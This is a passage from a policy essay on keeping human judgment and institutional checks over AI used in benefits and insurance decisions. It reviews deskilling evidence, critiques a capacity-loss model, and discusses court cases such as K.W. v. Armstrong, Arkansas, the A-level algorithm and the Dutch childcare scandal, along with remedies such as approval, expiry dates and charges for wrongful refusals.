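If people stay in practice and delegation is constant, capacity settles at g ÷ (g + δD). An agency that delegates half its decisions and restores 12% of its missing capacity a year would settle at 75% of full capacity. If a budget cut reduced that 12% to 1%, it would settle at 20%. The result depends heavily on whether the agency keeps paying for training. Managers facing constant crises may well be tempted to cut it, but legislators can see this and restore the money.

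The reported delays are also inconsistent. The figure gives 18 years without safeguards and 25 with registers and impact rules, a gain of seven years. The main text gives 15 to 20 years without them and 25 to 35 with them, a gain of more than 12 years between the midpoints. An appendix puts the gain at 5 to 10 years. Readers can't tell which is right because Sahoo does not specify how delegation responds to capacity or how a register enters the equation.

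The figure's margins of error (18 ± 3 years and 25 ± 4 years) also look too small. With slower rates of loss, an institution with no safeguards lasts 40 to 50 years, longer than one with protected funding lasts at the baseline rates. With faster rates, it lasts only 8 to 12 years.

The baseline rates have weak support. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for the effects of privatising Britain's prison service, but the country's first privately run prison opened in 1992. One of his sources for complex skills fading by 10% to 20% a month is an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He also uses a reported loss of 10% to 15% a month to support a rate of 10% to 15% a year, although a 10% monthly loss compounds to about 72% over a year.

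He checks the model against US federal spending between 2007 and 2024. He reports that spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion to $92 billion in constant dollars and never recovered from the financial crisis. He describes the $150 billion as about 86% of all federal spending, which would make the whole budget about $174 billion. The official total for 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was less than 6% of it.

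The 86% may be a share of only the two categories Sahoo counted, prevention and emergency response. Even then, the figures would describe money moving between parts of a budget, not officials becoming worse at questioning AI. Sahoo accepts that his rates are uncertain and that one country's budget is not enough to validate the model. The model gives someone deciding whether to fund a register no good reason to expect the register to last seven years rather than seventy, and no evidence that redesign would last longer.

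### What happens to people's skills

The evidence from medicine is more direct, because researchers can count what doctors find with and without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

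According to the summary in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the patients before and after were different people. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen, but other differences could have lowered it. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and Zhou notes it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

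A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

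| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first and last phases.

This trial could have missed a moderate loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors' growing experience may hide some of the damage from relying on AI. Among the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall of almost a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

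The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, people can regain capacity, which Sahoo's equation rules out. But Joan's caseworker is more like the Polish doctors, because she has to question software she uses every day.

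There is little other evidence from medical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

Laboratory experiments can assign people to use AI at random, but they are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. Participants chose whether to ask, so differences between those who did and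 those who didn't may explain some of this.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites an experiment that found no later decline. It also describes a study of school mathematics in which unrestricted AI harmed pupils' later work, while a tutoring version that guided them largely avoided the problem. The form of the help seems to matter, so hiding the software's proposal until a caseworker has recorded her own decision might protect her skills as well as her accuracy.

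None of these studies followed benefits staff or loan officers over several years. The studies give an agency good reason to monitor its reviewers' skills, but they don't support a fixed loss of 8% a year.

### Whether law can hold off competition

If human review is worthwhile but any insurer that pays for it loses customers, a law could require all insurers to provide it. Neither insurer in the earlier example could then undercut the other by dropping review to save $25 million. An insurer that wants to keep its reviewers might welcome the law. California and Arizona have adopted rules of this kind for the insurers they regulate. But the rule has to be enforceable. If inspectors find only one skipped review in a thousand, an honest insurer may still lose business to a dishonest one.

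*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, applies this reasoning more widely. It argues that governments can regulate companies, that only a few states and large AI companies would need to cooperate, and that slow changes give people time to notice problems and respond. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI reliably serves their interests. According to the essay, power could become concentrated among a few owners and officials, but they probably wouldn't lose it themselves. That wouldn't protect Joan, because the agency's director could have complete control over the software and still let it refuse her wrongly.

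One answer is that governments also compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how policymakers who fear that China or the United States will dominate AI remove safeguards to try to win the race. Abiri thinks this is a mistake, but policymakers who believe it will work can still repeal a good law. Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect, partly because of federal pressure.

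Competition is a weaker reason to drop safeguards on allocation decisions than to drop safeguards on building advanced AI. A lender generally has to follow the law where its borrowers live, so it can't escape a review rule just by moving its head office. And a country won't fall behind in AI because a caseworker spends 20 minutes reading Joan's file. The greater danger is that a government weakens all its AI rules together, including those that have little to do with competition.

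Lobbying is harder to dismiss. An insurer that could save $25 million a year by ending review has reason to spend several million to change the law. Each policyholder has much less at stake and may not know the rule exists. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a "shell game" in which each specialist assumes that some system outside her field will solve the problem. An economist might rely on regulation, for example, without asking whether companies could use their new wealth to influence the regulators. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could happen but give no cases showing how often it does. The recent laws in California and Arizona suggest insurers can't block every rule they might dislike.

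Public agencies face a different kind of pressure. Joan can't take her claim to a competing benefits agency, and hers won't go out of business if another one automates faster. No competitor forced agencies to use Robodebt or MiDAS, which did enormous harm. Budgets and savings targets can push an agency towards delegation just as strongly, but ministers and legislators set them and can change them, so giving up human review is a political choice.

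A legislature could also require staff to keep practising without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. A benefits agency that handles 10,000 files a month could have caseworkers decide 500 of them without seeing the software's proposal. If each took an extra half hour, this would take 250 more staff hours, and the agency would also get 500 independent decisions to compare with the software's.

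It is not clear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors kept doing many examinations without AI, and their results in those still fell. Caseworkers may need to learn which errors they missed, as airport screeners do, rather than just working without the software some of the time.

Any such rule can also become a formality. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. According to its public register entry, caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show whether caseworkers were short of time or had to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff. The participant was describing how the safeguard could fail, not measuring how often it did. However, Polish job counsellors worked under similar conditions and rarely changed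 the software's result.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that predictions of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance, conflict and changes in public opinion. Houston's teachers, Robodebt's victims and Michigan's unemployment claimants all fought back, and the institutions eventually stopped using the methods that had harmed them. Jedlička does not estimate how often resistance will succeed, and he uses historical comparisons to illustrate patterns, not to predict what will happen with AI.

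Those victories also took years and needed lawyers, experts and judges who could understand what had gone wrong. Resistance can slow the loss of human judgment, but it becomes harder if too much of that judgment is already gone. To catch this loss early, an agency can test its staff every year on comparable sets of claims with known answers, some with the software's proposal and some without. If their unaided results fall for two or three years in a row, the agency should restore training and reduce delegation while it still has people who can teach the work.

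## Changing who decides, who pays and who can stop the system

An agency that notices its caseworkers losing their skills can restore their training, but no procedural safeguard requires it to. The managers who cut the training decide whether to bring it back. Institutional redesign takes some of these decisions away from them, for example by letting outsiders refuse permission to use the software or by charging the agency for its mistakes.

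### Proof and permission before use

Most oversight rules let an agency adopt software as long as a person reviews the output. For high-stakes decisions, Green would require the agency to justify the software in a published report and get democratic approval before adopting it.

The report would first address whether software should be used in the decision at all. That depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and whether the software is trustworthy. Green calls software trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. He expects stronger proof where mistakes do more harm.

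| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy software | People mostly decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy software | Software mostly or entirely decides | People mostly decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

Joan's claim probably belongs on the right of this table. The law sets a definite test, whether the claimant needs help on most days, but somebody has to judge what counts as needing help. Even very accurate software should therefore do no more than assist the caseworker.

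The report must then show that people and the software work well together. Developers would first run quick experiments with ordinary volunteers, then repeat them with the professionals who will use the tool. After the launch, the agency would keep checking, for example for racial disparities in overrides. Green assumes by default that human oversight doesn't work, so an agency could not rely on it without evidence that it does.

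Laboratory experiments are a weaker test than planting errors in a live queue, because participants know they are being watched and don't have two hundred files to clear. But an agency has no live queue before launch, so it would have to run an experiment to get permission, then plant errors after launch to keep that permission.

Green's model for the approval stage is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses, effects and rules. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting, then votes. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how it dealt with them. Green offers both as workable models, not as proof that approval leads to better decisions.

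Public approval would address two failures that better reviewers can't. It would make the leaders who chose the software answer for it, so they couldn't easily blame the caseworker who signed. It would also give Joan's neighbour somewhere to object to the 0.60 cut-off before it harms her. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* makes a similar argument about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Careful appeals can make how a company applies its rules more acceptable, but they don't justify letting that company write the rules.

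### Banning some uses

Some uses of software may be unjust even when the software is accurate. Banning such uses avoids the risk, raised by Green, that good human review will make them harder to oppose because an agency could cite its quality control as a reason to continue.

Bans have a mixed record. As Pi, Lichner and colleagues recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a coalition of 26 organisations campaigned against facial recognition in San Francisco, and in May 2019 the city's legislators voted 8–1 to stop city agencies from using it. A lawsuit later accused the police of getting round the ban. In Europe, 62 civil society organisations asked for bans on several uses of AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed most of the others as high-risk, so organisations could continue them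 under conditions.

For allocation decisions, it usually makes more sense to ban one function than a whole tool. California's rule on medical necessity, for example, allows software to help process a request but not to refuse it. A ban on all predictive scores in child protection would have ruled out the American trial in which children had fewer hospital admissions for injury. A legislature could also restrict the data a tool uses, such as by forbidding fraud software from using nationality, without banning the software itself.

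### Making wrongful refusals cost something

A contractor that earns money only from refusals, as in WISeR, has a reason to refuse. A fixed fee for each review, whatever the result, would remove that reason but reward rushing. Part of the fee should therefore depend on the contractor's accuracy in a random sample of reviews that outsiders have checked.

A fixed fee doesn't help when the decision-maker keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, as an insurer does. Compensation for wrongful refusals could remove that gain, but the amounts would have to be large. Suppose each wrongful refusal saves the payer an amount S, and only a share q of wrongful refusals ever come to light. The payer stops gaining from them only if each one that comes to light costs it

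S ÷ q

In the invented register entry, appeals corrected 24% of wrongful refusals. If S is $20,000, each successful claimant would have to receive about $83,000: the $20,000 she was owed plus $63,000 in compensation. Legislators would be reluctant to pay that, and the other 76% of people wrongly refused would still get nothing.

Charging the agency for errors that nobody has appealed would be fairer. In the same example, the independent panel's sample implied about 1,520 wrongful refusals that nobody had challenged. A law could make the agency pay $20,000 for each of them, or $30.4 million in total, into a fund that it doesn't control. The fund's managers would use the money to find and pay the people the agency had wrongly refused. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be from roughly $20 million to $40 million, and the agency would dispute the estimate. A sample four times as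 large would halve that uncertainty.

The law would also have to charge the agency for wrongful approvals, or the agency could avoid the charge by approving everyone. A charge on a public agency falls on taxpayers or other claimants unless the legislature covers it. Medicare already pays its ordinary contractors according to the cost of their reviews, so removing the reward for refusals is practical, but charging for estimated errors seems to be untried.

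### Idaho's unfinished replacement

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a group of disabled people won a court case over Idaho's budget software. The state agreed to replace the software but still hasn't finished doing so almost ten years later.

The plaintiffs are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for care in an institution but live at home or in the community. Idaho's Medicaid programme gives each of them an annual budget for support, and it had begun setting the amounts with a new formula. Courthouse News reported that some people lost more than half their budget. The plaintiffs sued on 18 January 2012, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page of the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. State officials first called the formula a trade secret. They later offered to show it to 12 residents if they promised to keep it confidential, but the residents refused,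 according to the Associated Press (2016).

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the court then let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the programme and everyone applying to it, so its rulings also protected people who had never appealed. In March 2016 it found the formula so unreliable that using it violated due process. It also found that the letters announcing cuts were inadequate, and that the state had to find someone to help each person before confirming a cut.

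Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the state agreed to develop a new tool, with a goal of finishing in two years. Until the tool is ready, each person keeps the highest budget she has had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

After the state had gone three years without a new tool, the court set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed. One reason was a condition on extra federal money during the pandemic. Federal officials wanted Idaho to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The department decided on its own to wait until the condition expired, without looking for money to run both or asking the court for an extension.

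The other reason was that the publisher of the new assessment refused to let claimants see its user manual. In August 2023 the court held that hiding the manual would be unconstitutional, calling the plan "antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The judge suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help people challenge their results, or that the state could find a more open tool, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). But the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another assessment. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped select the publisher's assessment, apparently without anyone asking whether the manual could be made public.

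The two sides still disagree about who caused the delay. In a January account published by the Idaho Legislature (2026), the department says it was on course to finish in June 2022 and stresses that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. But Judge B. Lynn Winmill had held the department in contempt in March 2025 for missing the deadline. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring, but refused to change the interim rules because he thought that would further delay the new tool. After 13 years on the case, he said that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

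The court has also appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides choose a tool and reports to the judge. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities reported that the state had narrowed its options to three. Pi and colleagues found that the replacement was still incomplete in 2026.

The interim rule has probably helped the plaintiffs more than the order to build a new budget tool, because it took effect without new software and has protected their budgets throughout the delay. But they can use those budgets only if someone will provide the care. In 2026 Idaho's legislature cut payments to supported living providers by $21.8 million a year, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Some legislators argued that earlier increases had been meant partly for a budget tool that never arrived. Providers' rates will still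 be 33% higher than four years earlier, but one owner warned that the cuts would force some providers to close.

### Stopping a system from outside

Idaho's interim rule could also be a model for giving an outside body the power to suspend software. A regulator will hesitate to suspend a system if thousands of people would then get no decision. The law should therefore specify in advance how the agency will handle cases during a suspension. Existing payments could continue, staff could decide urgent new claims without the score, and the agency could postpone other refusals. This would cost money and create a backlog, so the agency might need emergency staff.

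A suspension should also stay in force until a court lifts it, even while the agency appeals. Pi and colleagues describe how Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring its workers and continued the monitoring in the meantime. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. A benefits agency can't make that argument, but it could appeal for years.

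Group challenges make suspension more likely, because a court that hears one person's claim may correct only that person's allocation. The Idaho plaintiffs could challenge the formula because they represented everyone it affected. Their main cost was legal work, and the court awarded their lawyers $115,380 just for the dispute over the completion deadline. Without awards like that, few lawyers could afford to represent people on low incomes for so long.

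The burden of proof matters most in close cases, as the contempt ruling illustrates. Nobody disputed that Idaho had missed the deadline, so the state had to prove that it had taken every reasonable step to comply. The judge thought the state had made serious efforts and called the question close, but ruled against it. If the plaintiffs had been required to prove a lack of effort, they might well have lost.

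A similar rule would help Joan if her agency had no good evidence about where her son lives. Robodebt made people disprove debts that the department had never established. Putting the whole burden of proof on the agency would go too far for new claims, because Joan knows much more than any official about the help she needs. A reasonable rule would have her provide evidence of that need and have the agency prove anything it takes from its own records or software. The agency would then pay some ineligible people because its records are too poor to show that they don't qualify, which would also give it a reason to improve those records.

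An expiry date also puts the burden on the agency. Permission to use the software ends on a fixed day unless the approving body renews it after seeing new figures for errors and catch rates. Without an expiry date, critics have to collect enough evidence to stop a system that is already running. A one-year limit on MiDAS would have forced Michigan's unemployment agency to defend its error rate in 2014, after only a year of automated accusations.

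There seems to be little evidence on how expiry dates work for decision software. Renewal could easily become routine if one committee had to renew forty systems in an afternoon. Expiry dates also need a fallback like Idaho's, because otherwise the committee will renew a bad system to avoid disrupting payments. The deadlines in Idaho's settlement had no automatic consequence for the state, so the plaintiffs had to go back to court each time it missed one.

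### Money and deliberation that managers can't take away

Sahoo wants to protect some safeguards from legislators as well as managers. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change and nobody could divert in a crisis. He accepts that this is wasteful, since these institutions would keep the money even when people urgently needed it elsewhere.

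He would also require human deliberation on high-impact choices, with no exceptions for speed. He argues that people who stop deliberating lose the ability, and he accepts slower decisions to preserve it. He doesn't claim that people make better decisions than AI. Separate forums for different regions, sectors and generations would debate what AI systems should aim for, and could use AI to process information but not to replace the debate. Finally, he proposes "firewalls" such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech, to stop companies from turning wealth into influence over government.

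The evidence for this programme comes from Sahoo's own modelling, and his equation for lost capacity can't produce the recovery he reports. In another of his simulations, the forums reduce the harm from outdated AI goals, which he measures as "welfare divergence", from 68% to 25% by 2050. That is also an assumption about the future, not a result from any real forum. The firewalls would restrict speech and investment across a whole economy, which is a drastic step to take for an effect that nobody has measured.

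Some of his ideas make sense on a smaller scale without the model. A legislature could give Joan's agency a separate budget for unaided practice and independent sampling, and forbid managers to spend it on anything else. Legislators could still cut that budget, as Idaho's legislators cut payments to care providers. Constitutional protection would prevent this, but if changing the budget required a two-thirds majority, just over a third of legislators could keep a useless programme running. For a benefits agency, an ordinary statute and published spending figures seem a better compromise.

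*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a centre of power alongside people, companies and the state, and calls for checks and balances among all four. This approach may become useful as AI systems act more independently. In Idaho, though, the obstacles were a state department, a publisher and a federal funding condition, so dividing power among the organisations involved matters more for allocation decisions.

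### Arkansas, Britain and the Netherlands

Arkansas began using an algorithm in 2016 to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. Nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. According to Pi and colleagues, officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours. The officials also argued that claimants had to finish the agency's own appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument.

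In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm because the state had adopted it without properly consulting the public. Green wants to extend this kind of consultation rule to all high-stakes software. The state gave some people back pay but resisted a wider audit, and it eventually abandoned the algorithm. The dispute lasted seven years by Pi and colleagues' count.

After the summer exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered almost 40% of the grades. The results came out on 13 August. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called them "robust" and "dependable", but students protested, and on 17 August the British government switched to the teachers' grades.

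It could act that quickly partly because it already had the teachers' grades. Hundreds of thousands of students had also received their results on the same morning, and everyone knew who was responsible. In Arkansas, people lost their care hours separately and at home, and the state had no ready substitute. The teachers' grades were easy to substitute but not necessarily fair. They were much more generous than grades in earlier years, which made places at some universities harder to allocate.

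The Dutch tax authority selected childcare benefit claims for fraud checks using an algorithm that treated dual and foreign nationality as signs of risk. Officials then demanded large repayments from thousands of families, often over small paperwork mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised the wronged families at least €30,000 each. According to Pi and colleagues, the dispute lasted eight years.

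Parliament later gave officials more freedom to consider hardship when reclaiming benefits. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit in 2023 to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. The hardship reform may matter most to families. The algorithm helped to choose whom officials investigated, but a strict repayment rule meant that a missing signature could leave a family with a ruinous debt. A fairer algorithm would have spread those debts more evenly but would not have reduced them.

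### What forces an institution to change

These four disputes are among 43 that Pi and colleagues analysed. In each one, people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or regulated AI. The researchers found 87 possible cases in a database of AI incidents, earlier studies and the news, and narrowed them down. Not all concern allocation, since the collection also includes chatbots, police surveillance and data centres. Institutions resisted in six main ways:

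| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions. |
| Denying or playing down harm | An eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. |
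| Defending the system | Stanford University said it had intended "an ethical and equitable process" for allocating Covid vaccines. |
| Withholding information | UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose about its care prediction tool. |
| Conceding a little, or slowly | Jordan made minor changes to an algorithm for cash assistance and left it largely in place. |

Pi and colleagues also identify five factors that affected the results. Challengers did better when they could trace a definite harm to a particular organisation, and when they formed coalitions that attracted attention. Institutions gave way more easily when they had a cheap alternative and the dispute didn't threaten their central interests. Challengers also needed a court or regulator that could enforce its decisions. How they framed the dispute mattered too. When Idaho claimed trade secrecy, the plaintiffs could argue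 that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge its formula, so they didn't have to prove how the formula went wrong.

One factor couldn't make up for the lack of another. A large coalition achieved little if nobody could enforce a ruling, and clear harm was not enough if the institution had nothing to replace the system with. Traceable harm mattered most early in a campaign, and enforcement after a victory. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage that needs continued monitoring and pressure.

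The collection can't show how often challenges succeed. The researchers relied on public sources, so famous disputes are over-represented, and they stopped adding cases once new ones no longer revealed new patterns. A claimant who phones an agency twice and gives up would never appear. The effect of publicity is also hard to judge, because publicity is partly why these cases were available to study. The six kinds of resistance are more useful, because someone drafting a rule can check whether it leaves room for each.

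### How redesign can fail

Redesign can become a formality, just as sign-off can. A city council that receives thirty technical reports in one evening has only minutes for each, and its members may depend on the agency's experts to explain them. The council's rejection rate doesn't measure how well it does its job, for the same reason that a caseworker's override rate doesn't. Outsiders could run a similar test on the council by giving members old reports with the names removed, including some about systems that later failed, and recording how many of those failed systems they would have approved.

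A lack of money can also weaken oversight. An inspector with the power to suspend any system in the country will rarely use that power if she has two assistants and no one who can read the software's logs. If the agencies she inspects also set her budget, they can prevent her from hiring the staff she needs.

Approval can also delay software that would have helped people. Suppose an agency's staff make 2,000 wrong decisions a year without software. A good system would reduce this to 1,200, and a bad one would raise it to 3,000. If approval takes six months, delaying a good system causes 400 avoidable errors. Without an approval stage, suppose a bad system runs for two years before anyone stops it, which causes 2,000 extra errors. If b is the share of proposed systems that are bad, and the approving body catches all of them, approval prevents more errors than it causes when

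b × 2,000 > (1 − b) × 400

This is true if more than one proposed system in six (about 17%) is bad. If the body catches only half of the bad systems, the threshold rises to about 29%. The case for advance approval is therefore strong for new and poorly tested software, and weaker for a minor update to a system with a good record. Green points out that an agency can still make other changes if a system is rejected. Joan's agency, for example, could update its household records while the council considers the software.

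Most of these reforms also need good procedure to work. The inspector can't know when to suspend a system unless someone has recorded its errors. A charge for wrongful refusals depends on files complete enough for outsiders to judge the cases again. The Idaho lawsuit began with people who had noticed their budgets fall and tried to find out why. If an agency gives no reasons and keeps no records, a court may have nothing to act on, even if the agency was wrong about thousands of people.

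### Choosing the smallest remedy that works

Redesign takes money and time, so it makes sense to start with the smallest change that would remove the cause of a failure. The table below identifies that change for failures that have already occurred or that Joan's case illustrates. Several need only a better procedure. For the rest, the last column gives the part of the institution that has to change.

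| Failure | Smallest change that would fix it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors sign refusals without opening the files (Cigna) | Treat refusals as automated until reviewers pass a planted-error test run by outsiders | Who decides whether review counts |
| Staff must justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it (Polish job centres) | Ask for a provisional decision and a reason before showing the software's answer | Procedure |
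| Benefits stop although the claimant has explained her absence (Indiana) | Continue payments until someone has considered her explanation | Who pays during the wait |
| A supplier keeps its scoring method secret (Houston, Idaho) | Buy software only if the contract lets people see how it assessed them | Procedure |
| Most people with a wrongful refusal never appeal (Medicare Advantage) | Have outsiders decide a random sample of refusals afresh each year | Procedure |
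| A department loses individual cases and keeps using the same method (Robodebt) | Suspend the method after a ruling against it, unless a higher court allows it to continue | Who can stop the system |
| A contractor earns money only when it refuses (WISeR) | Pay a fixed fee per review, with deductions for wrongful refusals and approvals | Who pays for errors |
| An agency keeps the penalties it imposes (Michigan) | Send the penalties to general public funds | Who gains |
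| Departments rate the risk of their own software (Canada) | Let outside auditors recheck a random selection and change the ratings | Who decides |
| Claimants have no say over the cut-off (Joan's neighbour) | Require an elected body to approve the cut-off before use | Who decides |
| A court-ordered replacement is years late (Idaho) | Set an expiry date for the old system, with a fallback that protects claimants | Who can stop the system |
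| Experts do worse without AI after getting used to it (Polish colonoscopy centres) | Protect a budget for unaided practice with feedback | Who controls the money |
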